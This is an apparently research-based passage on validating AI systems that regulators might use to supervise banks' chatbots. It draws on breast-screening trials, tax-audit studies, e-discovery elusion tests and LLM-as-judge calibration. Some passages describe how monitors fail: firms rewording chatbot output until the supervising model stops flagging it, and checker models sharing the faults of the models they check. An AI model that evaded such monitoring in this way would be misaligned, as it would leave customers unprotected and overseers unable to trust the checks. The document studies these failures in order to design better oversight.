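None of these plans specifies whether an agent may close a case. The FCA will have a strong incentive to let agents do so, because it regulates the conduct of about 35,500 firms and a reform that still needs legislation would make it responsible for checking about 60,000 legal, accountancy and company-service businesses for money laundering. EconoTimes reports that the FCA expects the transition to run from late 2028 through 2030.

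The AI "first responder" that the FCA envisages for wholesale markets would search trading data for suspicious patterns, although it may look like AI supervising AI because software places many of the orders. Rathi describes the tool as working alongside supervisors' judgement.

### Tools that read what the public sees

Two older tools, one in Germany and one in Britain, come closer to supervising AI output because they scan content that reaches the public instead of firms' reports about themselves. Germany's media authorities use KIVI, which the authority for North Rhine-Westphalia developed, to search websites and social media for material such as pornography accessible to children and incitement to hatred. Staff review its findings before an authority acts.

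The Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), which polices British advertising, collects online adverts and uses AI to pick out those likely to break its rules. It reported that the system processed 28 million adverts in 2024. Advertisers amended or withdrew 33,903 adverts that year, 94% of them as a result of proactive work that used the system.

Each tool works whether a person or a model wrote the text. If a firm's AI writes the property-bond advertisement with "8% a year" in the headline, the ASA's system can process it like any other. These tools show that a regulator can collect and filter large volumes of consumer-facing material and leave the decisions to people.

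The ASA's figures don't show how many breaches the system misses. About 32,000 corrected adverts out of 28 million could mean that it finds nearly every breach or only a small share of them. Similarly, the reviewers' records in the million-output example would look the same at 90% and 30% sensitivity. The table compares the main tools and plans.

| Tool or plan | Stage | What it reads | What people do | Error rates |
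|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCA agents for market monitoring | Exploring in June 2026 | Trading data | Add supervisory judgement | None published |
| FCA agents for casework | Idea in October 2026, no timetable | Firms' returns and intelligence | Make the difficult judgements | None published |
| Grading of payment firms' audit reports | Built by early 2025 | Auditors' reports | Choose firms to examine | None in Prenio's survey |
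| BaFin official's proposal | Proposed in October 2026 | Every financial filing | Make the decisions | None, as it isn't in use |
| FDA's Elsa | In use since June 2025 | Companies' submissions and safety reports | Choose whether to use it | None known |
| KIVI | In use | Websites and social media | Check what it finds | None known |
| ASA's ad monitoring | In use | Online adverts, including any that AI wrote | Decide on flagged adverts | Counts of corrected adverts, but no known miss rate |

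### Breast screening in Sweden

Medicine has a triage system with published figures for both false alarms and misses. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial tested whether AI could decide which mammograms needed the second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual two readers (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

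In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists turned on only after reading the images without them. The 368 mammograms that the software failed to score received the standard reading without AI. A regulator could copy that default, so that a technical failure sends a case to a person instead of closing it.

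The last three rows of the table show the results after two years of follow-up, from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The earlier results from Hernström and colleagues are above them.

| | AI-supported screening | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
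| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who had no cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

AI-supported screening found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. Finding more cancers doesn't help patients if the extra ones would never have caused harm, so Hernström and colleagues examined the types of extra cancers found in the AI group. Most were small invasive cancers that had not spread to the lymph nodes, and there was no increase in the least aggressive type of early cancer. If a model finds more breaches, a regulator should likewise check what kinds they are, since the extra ones might only be missing lines in disclosures.

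*Interval cancers* are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Counting them is the closest screening comes to counting missed cancers, although some are tumours that grew after the screening. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* that earlier studies found highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram in about 20% to 30% of interval cancers.

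The trial mainly tested whether the AI group would have at most 20% more interval cancers than the other group. It had 12% fewer, with a confidence interval from 35% fewer to 18% more. The trial therefore showed that AI-supported screening was not much worse on this measure, but not that it reduced interval cancers.

The researchers checked that the system was safe before they had the final result. They had decided in advance that the AI group had to have more than 3 cancers detected per 1,000 women when enrolment reached 80,000. Lång and colleagues report a rate of 6.1, compared with 5.1 for the usual method. As *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out, that difference was not statistically significant, so the interim analysis was evidence only that detection had not declined.

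### Why the radiologists may have done better

In MASAI, the AI decided who read each mammogram, showed the radiologists a risk score and marked suspicious areas, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from triage. Hernström and colleagues cite studies in Sweden and Hungary that added AI to the reading process in other ways and found only 4% to 5% more cancers. They think differences in software and workflow could explain the smaller gain.

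The radiologists also seem to have improved with practice. Those using AI detected 20% more cancers than the control group among the first 80,000 women, and 29% more over the whole trial. By subtraction, they found 94 cancers against the control group's 59 among roughly the last 26,000 women, though with numbers this small much of the difference could be chance. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists got used to the AI and came to trust it more as they learned how the recalled women's tests turned out. Reviewers at a regulator would similarly need someone to tell them what became of the cases they confirmed or rejected.

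Greater trust in the software did not lead the radiologists to accept every flag. The software put 655 mammograms in an extra-high-risk group, and the researchers told the radiologists to recall the women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. The radiologists recalled only 38.9%. This is encouraging evidence against the worst fears about automation bias, but it comes from specialists. Fourteen of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience reading mammograms, and they saw the whole image, not a summary.

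Showing reviewers risk scores is harder to reconcile with the advice that they should judge a case before seeing the AI's verdict. The MASAI researchers showed radiologists the scores so that they would look harder at high-risk mammograms and recall fewer healthy women from the low-risk group, an effect the researchers call a "beneficial bias". The trial had no group of radiologists who used the AI without seeing the scores first, so it can't show which order is better. A regulator that copied this design would also be encouraging reviewers to look less carefully at cases the model rates low-risk, which could be harmful if the model were wrong about a whole product.

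### Every mammogram still had a human reader

MASAI cut readings by 44% by dropping the second reader for most women. At least one radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial's coverage, in the sense used for the FCA's chatbot cases, was zero. Because MASAI did not test letting AI close cases automatically, it is not evidence that regulators can do so.

Older data allow a rough estimate of how many cancers would have been missed in MASAI if the software had cleared every mammogram that scored below 10. Lång and colleagues cite studies of the same version of the software in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If the same had been true of the 338 cancers in MASAI, 34 to 44 of them would have been missed. Clearing those mammograms would have saved about 49,000 readings, or 1,100 to 1,450 for each missed cancer. That is close to the one breach in 940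 cleared cases in the million-output example.

A newer version of the software was better at recognising cancers that screening had already found, but not those that came to light later. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared it with the version used in MASAI on past mammograms. The share of screen-detected cancers given the top score rose from 87.1% to 93.5%. For interval cancers, which came to light after screening, the share was 45.0% with the older version and 44.5% with the newer one.

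Some interval cancers may not have been visible at all, which would limit what any software could detect. Even so, the result is a reason for regulators not to test a new model only on breaches that supervisors have already found. A new version could score much higher on those and still miss as many of the other breaches as before.

### What random audits revealed about tax enforcement

Tax authorities have long had to choose a few cases from millions. The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits under 1% of individual tax returns and picks most of them with the help of software. It also audits a random sample for research. This sample includes returns that the software would not have selected, so it shows what the usual selection misses.

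Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023) used both kinds of audit in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*. The IRS doesn't record taxpayers' race, so the researchers estimated it from names and addresses. They found that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although it didn't use race to choose whom to audit. Most of the difference was among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-income workers.

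Underpayment alone didn't explain the gap. The researchers simulated other ways of choosing which of these claimants to audit. A system that selected claimants with the largest amounts of unpaid tax did not audit Black claimants at higher rates. Systems designed to avoid audits that found nothing wrong tended to audit them at higher rates, as did systems designed to detect wrongly claimed credits instead of all unpaid tax.

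An agency's choice of target can change which returns it audits. In a hypothetical example, one return has a 90% chance of containing a $1,000 error in a tax credit, and another has a 50% chance of hiding $10,000 of tax on business income. An agency that wants to minimize fruitless audits will choose the credit claim, because only 10% of such audits would find nothing. An agency that wants to recover the most tax will choose the business return, because auditing it would find $5,000 on average instead of $900. If the two kinds of return are more common in different racial groups, the choice of target also changes the racial mix of the people audited.

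A regulator could easily make the same choice without noticing. In the million-output example, only 15% of flags are real breaches, so reviewers would ask for a model with fewer false alarms. Engineers could raise the share of flags that are real by tuning the model to look for breaches that are easy to confirm, such as missing disclosures, rather than subtle ones, such as advice that favours the bank's own products. Small firms with badly drafted disclosures might then receive more scrutiny, and large firms with polished but biased chatbots less.

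The tax study's lesson about targets also applies to a language model that judges another model's answers, although the software in the study selects people's tax returns. The need for random checks applies too, since the researchers needed random audits to see what ordinary selection had left out. Regulators usually lack information about customers' race or language, so they would also need a way to estimate these to find a similar disparity in cleared cases.

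### When automated reports swamp investigators

A triage system can also fail by passing on too many cases. American online platforms must report apparent child sexual abuse material to the CyberTipline, a national clearing house that forwards reports to the police. Platforms find much of this material with software, and the CyberTipline received more than 36 million reports in 2023.

Grossman, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2024) interviewed police, platform staff and others for *The Strengths and Weaknesses of the Online Child Safety Ecosystem*. They found that investigators were overwhelmed and struggled most to decide which reports to deal with first. Two reports could look much the same even though one led to a child in danger and the other led nowhere. Many reports lacked information that would have helped investigators tell them apart. If software had flagged an image and no platform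 employee had looked at it, the police sometimes needed a warrant to open the file.

Platforms have good reason to report when in doubt, because they can be punished for failing to report and the police bear most of the burden of a useless report. Banks would be in a similar position if their AI agents reported possible breaches directly to the FCA's agents, as Mills suggests they might one day. A bank that reported every doubtful conversation could say that it had hidden nothing, and the regulator would have to find the few that mattered.

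The five minutes allowed for each flag in the million-output example is realistic only if the flag arrives with the conversation, the account terms and the relevant clause. If reviewers had to ask the bank for missing documents in a tenth of the 58,500 flagged cases, and each request took half an hour, that would add 2,925 hours to the 4,875 already needed. Requiring complete evidence before an agent can submit a report may therefore save more time than a small improvement in the model's accuracy.

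### Which findings carry over to AI output

Doctors and regulators work under very different conditions, which limits MASAI's relevance to the FCA even though some of the numbers are similar. Counting both screen-detected and interval cancers, about 0.8% of the women in the AI group had cancer, close to the 1% base rate in the million-output example. The trial's 80.5% sensitivity is in the same range as a good supervising model's.

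| | Breast screening | Tax audits | Supervision of AI output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a person see every case? | Yes, in MASAI | No | No |
| How do misses come to light? | Later diagnoses | Random audits | Audit samples and some complaints |
| What settles whether there was a problem? | A biopsy | An audit, though taxpayers can dispute it | Expert judgement, and experts often disagree |
| Can the other side learn to pass? | No | Yes | Yes |
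| Could the checker share the errors of whatever produced the case? | No, a tumour isn't a model | Unlikely | Yes |

The biggest difference between cancer screening and chatbot supervision is follow-up. Most women with a missed cancer eventually develop symptoms, see a doctor and appear in a cancer registry. Lund University quotes Kristina Lång, who led the trial, as saying that enough time had passed "to assess the cancers that we did not detect within screening". Waiting would not reveal every breach by a chatbot, because a customer steered towards the bank's own fund may never learn that a better one existed.

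A regulator could match later complaints with the cases its system had cleared, much as the Swedish researchers matched patients with later diagnoses. This would be cheap and worth doing, but it would undercount the model's misses for every kind of breach that customers don't notice. The regulator might find 200 missed fee errors and no cases of biased advice, even if biased advice was more common.

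Unlike tumours, firms also respond to the software used to check them, and this can cause trouble even when they are honest. Suppose a bank receives many flags and adjusts its chatbot until they stop. Some changes will correct bad advice, but others may only replace phrases that the supervising model recognises with phrases it doesn't. The bank sees fewer flags in both cases and may believe it has solved the problem. If the supervising model's sensitivity was 90% on answers the chatbot gave before the changes, it could be far lower on the answers given afterwards.

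The evidence that experienced reviewers will reject many of an AI's flags applies better to regulators, provided the reviewers can see the original material and have time to examine it. So does the finding that moving human attention towards riskier cases can catch more problems with less work. MASAI supports this finding most directly where a regulator already has people read every case. For example, if two FCA officers now assess each application from a firm seeking to enter the market, AI could help decide which applications need both. At least one officer would still read each application, and the FCA could follow the firms it admitted to see which later broke the rules.

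## How to test a supervising system before relying on it

A regulator has to look for missed breaches before the system launches, by having people read outputs and comparing their verdicts with the model's. The Swedish researchers could wait two years for missed cancers to come to light, but if a regulator waited, the system would be closing real cases in the meantime.

The definition of a breach and the pass mark need to be set before anyone sees the results, because people could otherwise adjust them to fit.

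| Step | In the savings-account example | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the breach and the case | A breach is any statement about fees or access that contradicts the account terms, and a case is a whole conversation | Testers argue afterwards about whether a miss was really a miss |
| 2. Obtain reference verdicts | Three supervisors read each conversation separately, without seeing the model's verdict | One supervisor's habits become the standard |
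| 3. Fix the tolerable miss rate | The model may miss at most 10% of these breaches | Whatever rate the model achieves starts to look acceptable |
| 4. Test the model | It judges conversations that its developers have never seen | The score reflects how well the developers tuned it to the test |
| 5. Try out the whole chain | Model, routing rule and reviewers process live cases, but their decisions have no effect | Missing documents and reviewers' mistakes come to light only after launch |

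The tolerable miss rate should depend on the harm a missed breach could cause. A rate of 10% might be acceptable for misquoted fees but far too high for advice on pension transfers. The pass mark has to be stricter than the tolerable rate, to allow for luck. If a regulator wants 95% confidence that the model misses less than 10% of breaches, and tests it on 200 known breaches, it can accept at most 12 misses rather than 20. A model with a true miss rate of 5% would pass that test about 80% of the time.

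The regulator should test the exact model version, prompt and settings it plans to use. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, found that AI judges were right 96.5% of the time on average when they classified answers as accurate or not. But the judges' leniency fell by 28.9 percentage points with detailed prompts, and by up to 56.1 points with a different model.

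The test material also has to match the system's job. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) includes a checklist under which researchers should state whether their model judged AI output or labelled other text. A regulator should state this for its own tests too.

### How many cases the test needs

Suppose the model flags 180 of 200 known breaches. Its measured sensitivity is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 85% to 93%. For the 10,000 breaches in the million-output example, that interval corresponds to about 660 to 1,490 misses.

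Finding 200 breaches takes the most time. If 1% of outputs are breaches, experts would have to read about 20,000 random outputs, which takes 1,667 hours at five minutes each, or 5,000 hours if three experts read every one. The regulator could save time by having the second and third experts read only what the first marked as a breach, but then nobody would catch the breaches that the first expert overlooked.

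*Stratified sampling* reduces the number of cases experts must read by dividing the cases into groups and sampling some groups more heavily than others. For example, experts could read 2,000 of the 58,500 flagged cases and 10,000 of the 941,500 cleared ones. They would find about 308 breaches among the flagged cases and 11 among the cleared ones. The regulator then has to scale each count up to its group's real size, which gives roughly 9,000 flagged breaches and 1,000 missed ones, and a sensitivity of 90%. Without this scaling, sensitivity would appear to be 97% (308 of 319), because flagged cases are overrepresented in the sample.

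The estimate is still fairly rough. Eleven breaches in 10,000 cleared cases are consistent with about 520 to 1,850 misses overall, so sensitivity could be between 83% and 95%. The regulator has avoided 8,000 readings in exchange for a wider interval. Reading more flagged cases would barely narrow the interval, because the uncertainty comes from the small number of misses the experts found.

Choosing cases more cleverly than at random can make some measurements more precise. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues tested seven ways of choosing cases for experts to label in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, and measured the agreement between judge and experts up to 41% more precisely than with random samples. To estimate a miss rate, though, the regulator needs to know each case's chance of selection. If supervisors just pick cases that look interesting, the regulator can't use the results to estimate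 the miss rate for the whole market.

Instead of reading 100 outputs to find one breach, testers can plant one by changing "a penalty applies" to "free of charge" in an acceptable conversation. They then know the right verdict. But testers can plant only the breaches they think of, and a clumsy edit may clash with the rest of the conversation and make the breach too easy to spot. Old enforcement cases look more natural, but regulators publish many of them, so the answers may be in the model's training data. The supervising model may also catch invented errors but miss the chatbot's real ones because it makes the same mistakes. Planted cases are therefore useful for finding which kinds of breach a model can't detect, and random cases for estimating how many breaches it misses.

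### Random checks of the cleared cases

Testers can also start from the cleared cases and ask how many are breaches. If a share *r* of them are, the chance of finding none in *n* random checks is

(1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

If experts check a random sample of *n* cleared cases and find no breach, the regulator can be 95% confident that the true breach rate among cleared cases is below about 3/*n*. At a higher rate, the experts would find at least one breach in such a sample more than 95% of the time. If they check 3,000 cases, which takes 250 hours, and find no breach, the limit is 0.1%.

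A 0.1% limit is looser than it sounds, because in the million-output example it allows about 940 breaches among the cleared cases. If only 0.1% of all outputs were breaches, a model that cleared everything would have the same rate, and 3,000 checks would find no breach one time in 20. The regulator therefore has to compare the rate with the number of breaches among the flagged cases. The limit also holds only if the experts recognise every breach they read. If they overlook 30%, it rises from 0.1% to 0.14%.

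American litigants have used this kind of check for years. Each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents, and large companies use software to find them among millions of others. Lawyers then read a random sample of the documents the software did not select. They call the relevant share of this sample the *elusion rate*, and the check an *elusion test*.

In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), a dispute over the price of a drug, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ordered such a test. The judge reasoned that any search misses some documents and that a random sample would show how many. Mallinckrodt objected to the cost but gave no evidence of it. The parties were searching with keywords rather than AI, but the judge saw no reason to treat the two differently.

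The order called for 95% confidence and a margin of error of 2%, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents. Even if a sample of that size contained no misses, there could still be nearly 1,200 among the cleared cases in the million-output example. A regulator looking for rare breaches shouldn't copy the sample size just because a court accepted it.

### When a clean elusion test is wrong

In June 2026, the law firm Redgrave published a comparison of two reviews of the same 45,004 documents from an opioid archive. Cameron describes the results in *Gen AI TAR*. In one review, older software chose documents for a team of 24 people to read. An elusion test, which checks the documents the software left out, found nothing relevant, so the software reported that the review had found 100% of the relevant material. An expert then read 1,000 documents drawn at random from the whole collection.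 Based on the expert's judgements, the review had found only 64% of the relevant material.

Both figures were correct for what they measured. The reviewers had rejected relevant documents that the software sent them, and the elusion test did not cover those documents. A regulator that sampled only the cases its AI had cleared would similarly miss breaches that its reviewers had dismissed.

The other review used generative AI and found 88% of the relevant documents. It took one lawyer 18 hours, compared with 1,123 hours for the team. This is good evidence that AI can make difficult legal classifications, but the expert marked only 73 of the 1,000 documents as relevant, so the 95% confidence interval for the 88% figure runs from about 78% to 93%.

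The researchers also showed the expert the AI's reasoning on 151 documents he had marked not relevant. He changed his mind about ten and moved six more to "borderline". As Cameron points out, nobody knows whether the AI corrected the expert or merely persuaded him, because no second expert checked. A regulator should record its reference verdicts before any expert sees the model's reasons. If the reasons later cast doubt on a verdict, another expert can decide the case without knowing which answer came from the model.

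A better design samples every pile, as the same Illinois court did in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (2018). For reviews that use software, its order requires a sample of 500 documents that the review identified as relevant, 500 that people rejected and 2,000 that the software excluded. An expert reads all 3,000 in one mixed batch, without knowing where each came from. The table applies this design to the million-output example, again assuming that reviewers confirm 85% of real breaches and 10% of false alarms.

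| Pile | Cases | Real breaches | Breaches expected in the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flags that reviewers confirmed | 12,600 | 7,650 | 304 of 500 |
| Flags that reviewers rejected | 45,900 | 1,350 | 15 of 500 |
| Cleared cases | 941,500 | 1,000 | 2 of 2,000 |

A regulator that sampled only the cleared cases and trusted its reviewers on the rest would count 12,600 breaches found and about 1,000 missed, and would conclude that the system catches 93% of breaches. Sampling all three piles gives the true figure of 76.5%. But the sample of cleared cases is too small for such rare breaches, and a regulator would want a sample closer to 10,000 cases.

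Gaps of this size occur in practice. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, published by ACEDS, an association for specialists in electronic evidence, cites a 2024 study in which the elusion method's estimates of the share of documents found were 16 to 36 percentage points too high in five comparisons. It also reports that judges in lawsuits over insulin prices and Uber rejected proposals to rely on elusion alone and required the three samples instead.

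The *Broiler Chicken* order suggests that finding 70% to 80% of relevant documents is consistent with a good review, but expressly does not make this a pass mark. The importance of the missed documents also matters, so a regulator should read the documents its system missed as well as count them.

### A trial run that affects no one

To sample the reviewers' decisions, the regulator needs reviewers who are working with the system, which a trial run provides. For a few months, the model, the routing rule and the reviewers process copies of live cases while ordinary supervision continues. The system closes no real cases and sends no letters. Reviewers use the same screens and have the same five minutes per case as they would after launch.

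A trial can expose problems that a test on prepared cases would miss. For example, some banks may send conversations without the account terms, or breaches may be twice as common as expected, making the queue twice as long. The regulator can also compare the trial's findings with those of its ordinary supervisors over the same period, to see whether the system finds anything they missed.

The rule that the trial has no effect has one exception. If a reviewer discovers that a chatbot is costing customers their savings, the regulator can't ignore it for the sake of the experiment. It can pass the case to ordinary supervisors and still use the original verdicts in the trial's results.

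Reviewers may also behave differently in a trial. Some will take less care because nothing depends on their verdicts, and others will take more because their managers are watching. Mixing trial cases with reviewers' ordinary work would reduce this effect, and planted cases would show whether their accuracy changes after launch.

### From flags to breaches

The trial also produces a flag rate, which people may mistake for the share of outputs that are breaches. In the million-output example, the model flags 5.85% of outputs but only 1% are breaches. If the regulator knows the model's sensitivity and specificity, it can correct for the errors:

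true rate = (flag rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the estimated share of unacceptable outputs is 0.0085 / 0.85, or 1.0%. If specificity is 94.5%, the estimate drops to about 0.4%. At 94% it is below zero, which is impossible, so one of the inputs must be wrong. To measure specificity to within half a percentage point, experts would have to label about 7,300 acceptable outputs.

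*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025; International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) turns this 1978 formula into a procedure for AI judges. Experts label a separate *calibration set*, which is used to estimate sensitivity and specificity. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation in both the calibration set and the outputs under test. To get a narrower interval from the same number of labels, the researchers start with a pilot of about ten cases of each type and use the results to decide how many more of each to label.

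In simulations, intervals based on the uncorrected rate almost never contained the true value, while those based on the corrected rate did so about 95% of the time. The correction also works when breaches are much more common in the calibration set than in ordinary traffic, provided the model has the same sensitivity and specificity on both. This is useful for regulators, who will often build the calibration set from known breaches.

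Lee and colleagues also asked when it is better to skip the AI and have experts label a random sample. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two AI answers, a random sample gave a more precise result than any of the seven AI judges they examined. On an easier benchmark, even the small GPT-4.1-mini judge did better than the random sample.

When breaches are rare, experts can estimate their rate more precisely by reading a random sample of outputs than by using the same number of labels to correct the model's flag rate. With 7,300 labels and a base rate of 1%, the margin of error is about 0.23 percentage points for direct reading and about 0.6 points for correction.

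A regulator can combine human and model ratings. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) proposes a two-stage design in which the model rates every case and people rate a random sample. In its simplest form, the design estimates the average human rating by taking the model's average rating and adding the average difference between human and model ratings in the sample. Because the investigator sets each case's chance of human review, the estimate remains sound even if the model is poor, although people then have to review more cases for the same precision.

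A model reduces the number of human ratings needed by more when it can predict more of the variation in those ratings. In Kim's example, the model predicts 70% of the variation, so 65 human ratings combined with 2,000 model ratings give the precision of 200 human ratings. The reduction is much smaller in the million-output example, where the model predicts only about 13% of the variation because most of its flags are false alarms. By Kim's formula, matching the precision of 20,000 human labels would still take about 17,500 human labels.

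A correction that works for one firm's chatbot may fail for another's. Suppose 1% of outputs are breaches at each of two banks, but the supervising model has a specificity of 95% on the first bank's chatbot and 93% on the second's, perhaps because the second writes longer answers. If the regulator corrects both flag rates with the first bank's figures, the second bank's breach rate will appear to be 3.3%.

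*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a failure of this kind in real data. The paper measures a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than chance and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, one judge scored 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Using the same calibration to compare two models gave a confident but wrong result about which was more accurate. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's quality separately for each model. A regulator that wants to rank banks would therefore need expert labels from each bank, at least until it knows that the judge's error rates are similar across banks.

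### Languages, groups and kinds of breach

The regulator also needs a separate result for each language and group of customers, and these are less precise than the overall result because each is based on fewer cases. Suppose 160 of the 200 known breaches are in English and 40 are in other languages, and the model flags 150 of the English breaches and 30 of the others. Its sensitivity is 94% in English and 75% in the other languages. With only 40 cases, the true sensitivity in the other languages could be from about 60% to 86%.

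Getting a precise result for every group takes a lot of expert reading. At a 1% base rate, testers would have to read about 100,000 randomly chosen cases to find 200 breaches in each of five languages. They could translate planted cases instead, but a translated complaint may lack the slang, spelling mistakes and switches between languages that native speakers use. A sensible compromise would be to test every language with planted cases and have experts read random cases only in the languages where the model does worst.

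Testers also need to choose the right measure. Karanicolas describes COMPAS, software that American courts have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In its audits, the developer compared accuracy between racial groups and found little difference, but missed that the software tended to overestimate the risk that Black defendants would reoffend and underestimate it for white defendants.

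Accuracy would be an even worse guide for rare breaches. The model could be equally accurate for two groups of customers even if its sensitivity were 90% for one and 40% for the other, provided its specificity were 95% for the first and 95.5% for the second. The regulator should therefore report misses and false alarms separately for each group.

The kind of breach can matter as much as the customer. Kim cites a study in which agreement between an AI judge and experts ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 aspects of empathetic communication. The two-stage design can use this variation by sending people more of the cases that the model predicts badly. In one example with two equal groups of cases, the best division needed 94 human ratings, while a poor one needed 195 for the same precision. The plan depends on a pilot study, though, and if the pilot overstates the model's accuracy, people will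 read too few cases.

The regulator should choose which groups to compare before it sees the results. If it compares 20 groups at 95% confidence, it can expect about one false warning even if the model performs the same on all of them. If a group does badly, the regulator should retest it on new cases rather than dismiss the result as chance.

### Who should run the test

The supplier can test a model most cheaply, but it wants to sell the model and could tune it to the test cases. The regulator understands the rules, but its staff who proposed the system may be reluctant to fail it. An independent body has less reason to favour a particular result, but may lack supervisory experience or legal access to customers' conversations.

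The regulator, the supplier and independent examiners can divide the testing so that none of them controls the result. The regulator would define the breach and set the pass mark, since those are policy decisions. The examiners would draw the sample, keep the test cases secret and calculate the results, using reference verdicts from experienced supervisors. The supplier would provide a fixed version of the model and could dispute individual verdicts afterwards.

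Where a supplier or firm holds the data, a simple precaution from competition investigations could help. Under a model agreement from the US Department of Justice, a company that uses software to select documents generates five random samples of those it has left out, and the government picks one or two. This prevents the company from choosing the sample that makes its search look best.

Before signing a contract, the regulator should also secure the right to see the test results. In *Schulte v. LinkedIn* (June 2026), the plaintiffs wanted elusion estimates and error rates for an AI tool LinkedIn was using to identify relevant documents. Berman, Ghavi and colleagues (2026), in *When the AI Is the Reviewer*, report that the judge refused their request because LinkedIn had made the disclosures the parties' agreement required and the plaintiffs had identified no specific fault. Two days later,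 another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of documents that reviewers had marked as irrelevant while training its software.

The parties in *James v. Cerebras Systems* avoided that uncertainty by agreeing in advance to exchange their prompts, validation figures and elusion rates, according to ACEDS's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026). A regulator buying a supervising model has more bargaining power than most litigants, at least until its staff depend on the product.

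### Standards from banking and medicine

Banks and medical device makers have had to validate models for years, but their standards haven't caught up with generative AI. The table compares *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued by the Federal Reserve and two other US bank regulators, with an FDA discussion paper on medical devices. The summary of the FDA paper is from Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

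| | US bank guidance, April 2026 | FDA discussion paper, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cover generative AI? | No, nor agentic AI | Yes, in medical devices |
| Is it binding? | No | No, it only seeks comments |
| Testing before use | Generally expected, with extra controls if a bank can't wait | Could vary with the device's risk |
| Who is responsible? | The bank | The maker of the finished device |
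| Models from outside suppliers | The bank validates and monitors them, even if it can't see the code | The maker tests the whole device, and the FDA wants ideas for detecting suppliers' updates |

The bank guidance replaced a version from 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", although banks should still decide what controls such tools need. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) said a request for information on these models was still only planned. A large American bank therefore has more detailed guidance on validating an old credit-scoring formula than on validating its chatbot. The guidance also isn't written for regulators' own tools.

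A regulator could still borrow its idea of "effective challenge", which means criticism from experts who understand the model, are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get it changed. Many organisations find knowledgeable, independent experts but neglect to give them that standing. If an examiner finds that the system misses half of all pension breaches, the finding is of little use if nobody has to delay the launch.

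Another lesson, from medical regulation, is to test the finished product in the setting where people will use it. Under the FDA paper, the device maker is responsible for evaluating the complete device, however well the underlying model has performed elsewhere. In April 2026, an FDA official said developers should validate AI on the population it is meant for, according to MedTech Dive. A financial regulator would therefore need to test the model with its own prompt, routing rule and reviewers, on conversations from its own market, even if the supplier reports a good score on a public benchmark.

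The FDA's broader guidance on managing AI devices over their lifetime has been a draft since January 2025, and the agency has put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its agenda. The discussion paper isn't even a draft of future rules. One of its questions is whether the FDA could accept more uncertainty before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. For a regulator relying on a supervising system, the same trade would be safe only if the monitoring included random checks of cleared cases and someone had the authority to switch the system off. A regulator might want to make that trade because finding 200 breaches before launch is slow and costly.

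## How reliability changes after deployment

Strong monitoring can make up for limited testing before launch only if it shows when the system is getting worse. A supervising system can get worse even if the regulator changes nothing, because the cases, models and firms can change after it is tested. *Drift* is a change over time in the cases or models that makes the test results out of date.

### New versions and new products

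The supplier may update the supervising model to write better code or cost less to run, without knowing that the new version is less accurate at interpreting exceptions in account terms. If the update lowers sensitivity from 90% to 80%, misses in the million-output example double from 1,000 to 2,000.

Supervision can also become less reliable when firms replace their models, even if the regulator keeps using the supervising model it tested. Suppose a fifth of all outputs now come from a new chatbot that shares many of the supervising model's faults, and the supervising model flags only 45% of that chatbot's breaches. If the new chatbot commits breaches as often as the others, overall sensitivity falls to 81% and the number of missed breaches rises to 1,900.

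Products and rules change too. A checklist for fixed-term savings accounts may contain no question that fits an account in which an AI agent moves the customer's money between banks. Confidence thresholds go out of date just as easily, and most of those that Kotte applied to a different data set failed.

### How a neglected sector comes to look clean

Reliability also decays because the system learns only from the cases it flags. Reviewers confirm some of the flags as breaches. Engineers then use those breaches to train the next version, and managers send staff to the sectors with the most breaches, so the breaches that the model missed affect neither training nor staffing.

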